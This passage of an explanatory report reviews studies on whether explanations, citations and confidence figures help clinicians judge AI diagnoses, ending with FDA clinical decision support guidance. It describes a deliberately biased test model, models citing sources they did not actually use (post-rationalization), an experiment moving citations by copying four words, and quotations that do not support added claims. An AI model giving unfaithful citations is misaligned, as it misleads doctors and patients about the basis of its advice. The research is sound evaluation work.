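In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The participants saw some predictions from an ordinary model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations that highlighted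 parts of the chest X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still did not recover from the bad advice. Like Rudin's two maps of the husky, the highlighted X-rays showed which areas affected the prediction but not how.

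Later research on image explanations has been no more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

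### What could reconcile the results

Whether a rationale improves decisions may depend largely on whether readers can check it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check each step of an explanation. If the explanation claims that Anna cannot sit next to Ben, the reader can look for the rule. Anyone can also notice that two sentences contradict each other, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. But someone who does not know a fact cannot judge a fluent statement about it, and only a skilled reader of scans can tell whether a lump looks the way the model describes.

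A single rationale can contain some statements that a professional can check and others that they may have to take on trust. Suppose a model suggests that a patient who had a knee operation has a blood clot in the lung, and its rationale cites a swollen calf and a faint shadow on the scan. A junior doctor can examine the calf in a minute but may have to rely on the model for the shadow. Examining the calf is worthwhile even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its suggestion.

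This account fits the results, but none of these experiments varied how easy a rationale was to check while keeping everything else the same. The visual puzzles are also hard to reconcile with it, because participants could see all the shapes. They may have struggled to match a description in words to a pattern. They also got only 24.6% of answers right without help, so many probably could not have recognised a faulty step.

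Whether a rationale helps also depends on the model's accuracy. When a model is right far more often than the doctor, almost any text that persuades the doctor to follow it will improve the average result. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone, using step-by-step reasoning, did better than any group of radiologists. Rationales from a more accurate model could therefore improve a hospital's diagnoses overall without making its doctors any better at catching the model's remaining mistakes.

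### What written cases leave out

Researchers who use vignettes decide how often the model is wrong. Cohen and colleagues set the error rate at 40%, and half of the predictions Jabbour's participants saw came from the biased model. Mistakes may be much rarer on a ward, and doctors who have seen a hundred good answers in a row may stop reading the rationales. They may also learn over several months which kinds of answer to distrust. An experiment of ten or twenty cases cannot detect either change.

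Doctors in these studies also work with fixed information and no patient waiting. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and the reasoning in their study averaged 190 words. A doctor on a ward might not have time to read that much for every question. But a rationale might also prompt the doctor to examine the patient again or order a test, which isn't possible with a written case.

Accuracy scores count every mistake equally, and Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how much harm the wrong diagnoses could have done. If a rationale helps doctors name ten minor conditions correctly but leads them to dismiss one treatable cancer, their score will rise while patients may be worse off.

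The timing of a suggestion can also affect the results. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came early but made little difference after the doctors had formed their own ideas. RT Medical, however, recommends that radiologists write down their own diagnosis before consulting the model, to protect their confidence in that diagnosis. Researchers need this first diagnosis to calculate the adoption and retention rates, but asking for it may change how much the rationale influences the doctor.

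A hospital could avoid some of these problems by testing rationales in ordinary use. Its software would generate an answer and a rationale for every question but hide the rationale from randomly chosen doctors. Researchers could then compare both groups' decisions with the patients' confirmed diagnoses, with a separate count for cases in which the model was wrong.

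## Citations and stated confidence

Written rationales seem to help most when readers can check them. A citation makes checking easier by giving a doctor a source to compare with the answer, and a stated confidence level may help the doctor decide which answers most need checking. Doctors can use both without knowing how the model reached its answer.

### Why a citation does not explain the model

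Suppose a language model advises a doctor to tell a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, which can lower the risk of preeclampsia, and cites a clinical guideline. If the guideline recommends aspirin for patients like her, the doctor has a good reason to follow the advice. But the model may have based the advice on what it learned in training and only then found a passage that supported it. The citation would still justify the advice, even though the guideline had no part in producing it.

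Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means using a retrieval system like Saint-Luc's.) They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. In their example, a model that can name Berlin as the capital of Germany without a document cites one that says so. Nobody could tell from the answer whether the model had used the document.

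*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the sources cannot have influenced the prediction shown to the doctor. A random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and a language model with access to a medical reference work makes its own prediction and explains it. If the two predictions match, the doctor sees the random forest's prediction beside the language model's explanation. They matched 82% of the time in a preliminary test. The reference work may support the random forest's prediction, but the random forest never received its text.

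A correct citation is enough for the pregnant patient. Faithfulness matters more to the hospital when a guideline changes. If the model takes the aspirin dose from the guideline, its advice should change when the hospital replaces the document. If the model relies on what it learned in training, it may keep giving the old dose and cite the new guideline for it.

### Moving a citation with four words

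In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a citation can move to the wrong source. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, five passages with each question and told it to cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

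One question was who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% for a larger model, but they counted only the runs in which the original statement reappeared, so their figure is not comparable with these.

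Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the cartoon passage did contain part of the answer once they had added the words. Either way, matching words were sometimes enough to make the model cite a passage that did not establish the fact. The model was small and the questions were not medical, so these rates are not estimates for a hospital's assistant.

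Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained this way to search for information. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that when training rewarded only the final answer, 31.8% of a medical agent's claims had no citation or had citations that did not support them.

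### How often quotations support medical claims

A doctor who only wants to justify a decision still needs the source to support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Doctors may not check all three. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians said they judged a model's references by the reliability of the source, and that checking them gave a sense of security. But a model can cite a reliable journal for something the journal never published.

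Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured support claim by claim. They wrote 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and gave 14 models the relevant sections. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and another language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

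| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Same, after a search of the sections for missing evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

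The best model still made 123 claims that its quotations did not fully support, more than one for every two answers. Most fell short because the model had added details. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. A doctor who glanced at the quotation would see the right drug, dose and disease, and could easily assume that it covered the timing too.

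The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read. So a doctor would have to search for the rest of the evidence behind Claude Opus 5's claims, but its low figure does not mean that most of them were wrong. Long sentences account for part of the difference between models, because they contain more details to support. Telling the models to support every point helped most of them, though a gap remained.

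The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims. Zhang and colleagues consider their test close to a best case, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. They also point out that a quotation can fully support a claim that is wrong, for example when the guideline is out of date.

### What 46 physicians did with the citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations relate to doctors' decisions. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and lists the passages behind its answer. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta.

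Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after their residency. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and up to five passages with the relevant sentences highlighted. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own. The researchers hid the titles of the sources so that a well-known source would not sway the physicians.

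Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Six of those 23 changes must have come after CORA had given the same correct answer as the physician, which suggests second thoughts or slips rather than persuasion.

The adoption and retention rates, which measure appropriate reliance, were 64.3% and 64.6%. Both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

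| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer after an initial error | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when the wrong answer had no apparent support.

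It was still reasonable for them to give weight to the passages. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. When most raters saw support for CORA's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. In the table, changing to an answer with apparent support corrected 93 errors and introduced 15. But checking for apparent support would have missed many of CORA's mistakes. The percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and that most raters saw support for 11 of those wrong answers.

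Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage that establishes the answer from one that is only about the right disease or drug. The aspirin quotation is also on topic but doesn't establish the answer.

### What the study leaves open about cause

The study does not show that citations caused these differences, because the researchers did not randomly assign apparent support. The physicians judged it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their own answer. The researchers told physicians to rate the passages separately from whether they believed CORA, but people may not be able to keep the two judgements apart.

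The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear whether the passages produced much of the gain in accuracy or the physicians would have gained as much from the answers alone. Some of the gain may also have come from thinking about the question a second time. Kim and colleagues did vary whether lay people saw links to sources, and the links reduced reliance on wrong answers.

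The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, but they do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of their collected questions for which CORA judged that it had found enough evidence. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the exam's answer key, reasoning that no source could truly have supported such an answer. But a current guideline might support an answer that an old key marks as wrong. In that case, some physicians who changed their answers were following good evidence.

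Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the main question. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages at all.

### What calibration means

A system can state how likely an answer is to be right instead of giving support for it. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Out of 100 answers that a calibrated system gives with 90% confidence, about 90 are correct.

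To measure calibration, researchers can sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 58 right. The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 8.5 percentage points. The average hides where the danger lies. A doctor who checks only the less confident answers would expect 5 mistakes among the others, but there are 20.

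A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has no calibration error, but a doctor can't use its figures to choose which answers to check.

A model can write "I am 90% sure" in its answer. Software can also calculate a confidence figure from the model's token probabilities, or from how often the same answer recurs when the question is asked many times. None of these figures is necessarily the probability that the answer is true. If a model gives the token "pneumonia" a probability of 71%, that is its chance of writing the word. Only a comparison with confirmed diagnoses can show whether about 71% of patients given that figure have pneumonia.

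Evidence from medicine gives little reason to assume that a model's stated confidence is reliable. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025) tested twelve models and found that they gave confident answers to exam questions even when none of the options was correct. Three developers of Saint-Luc's assistant and a colleague ran the tests. Those models are now old, and a hospital would have to test its own.

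### Whether a confidence figure would help

Researchers have not settled whether showing confidence improves clinicians' decisions. Cohen and colleagues showed lay people the probability of each option on law-school admission questions, and the participants' overall accuracy hardly changed. Doctors might use probabilities better because they have more knowledge to weigh against them. Chanda and colleagues suspect that confidence scores, like citations, could increase reliance whether or not they are accurate.

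Even a calibrated confidence figure can be too high in the cases where a doctor most needs it. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, but many of those were easy questions that the physician had also answered correctly. In 219 decisions, only one of the two was right at first, and it was CORA in 171 of them (78%). Its share would be even lower if cases where the two gave different wrong answers were counted.

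So a display of "87.5%" would be accurate over all the questions but too high for those on which the physician and the model disagreed. Physicians in this study would still usually have done well to switch to the model's answer. With a weaker model or better doctors, the model's accuracy in those cases could be low enough that doctors should keep their own answers. A hospital could therefore record doctors' initial answers during testing and report the model's accuracy separately for the cases in which they disagreed with it.

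### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation can determine how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets the law's four criteria. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's judgement, not replace it.

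The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails any one criterion normally counts as a device, which the FDA can regulate, but failing does not make it illegal. A system that reads X-rays therefore remains a device however well its recommendations are explained.

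The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers state whom the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant patient facts and identify missing information. Developers may use other approaches that achieve the same purpose. The FDA does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

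Software that uses a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review, according to FDA's transcript of a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

### Which explanations could pass

A quotation from a current guideline, next to the patient's matching details, comes closest to what the FDA accepts. One FDA example is software that lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guideline, shows how the patient fits the criteria for each treatment and reports any missing data. A readable score such as CRB-65 could work similarly if the doctor can see the inputs and the studies behind it.

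A bare link to a source would probably not be enough for a doctor to review a recommendation. The FDA rejects an example in which software ranks treatments for depression using a database of studies, because the doctor can't read the full reports or see which studies best match the patient. A written rationale could help by connecting the patient's details to sources, but the developer would still have to describe the data and the testing. A confidence figure alone doesn't give the doctor any evidence to review.

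Explanations of the model can also help. In another rejected example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. One of its faults is that doctors cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A faithful list of those variables would fix this. An attribution graph probably would not, because the FDA wants information that the intended user can understand.

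The guidance leaves some doubt about whether a model must have used the sources it cites. Several examples refer to the guidelines or studies that the software relies on. Read strictly, this excludes a guideline that the model cited but did not use, while a looser reading requires only that the doctor can judge the recommendation against the guideline. The looser reading fits the aim of having doctors use their own judgement, whereas a lender must give the reasons that actually led to its decision. But even on the looser reading, a developer should not say that a model bases its advice on guidelines without testing whether the guidelines affect the advice.

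Giving doctors the means to review a recommendation does not ensure that they review it well. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study read the highlighted passages with no patient waiting, yet they abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but an official said at the March briefing that the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests to use. A developer could include wrong recommendations with plausible citations in such a test and count how often doctors reject them.
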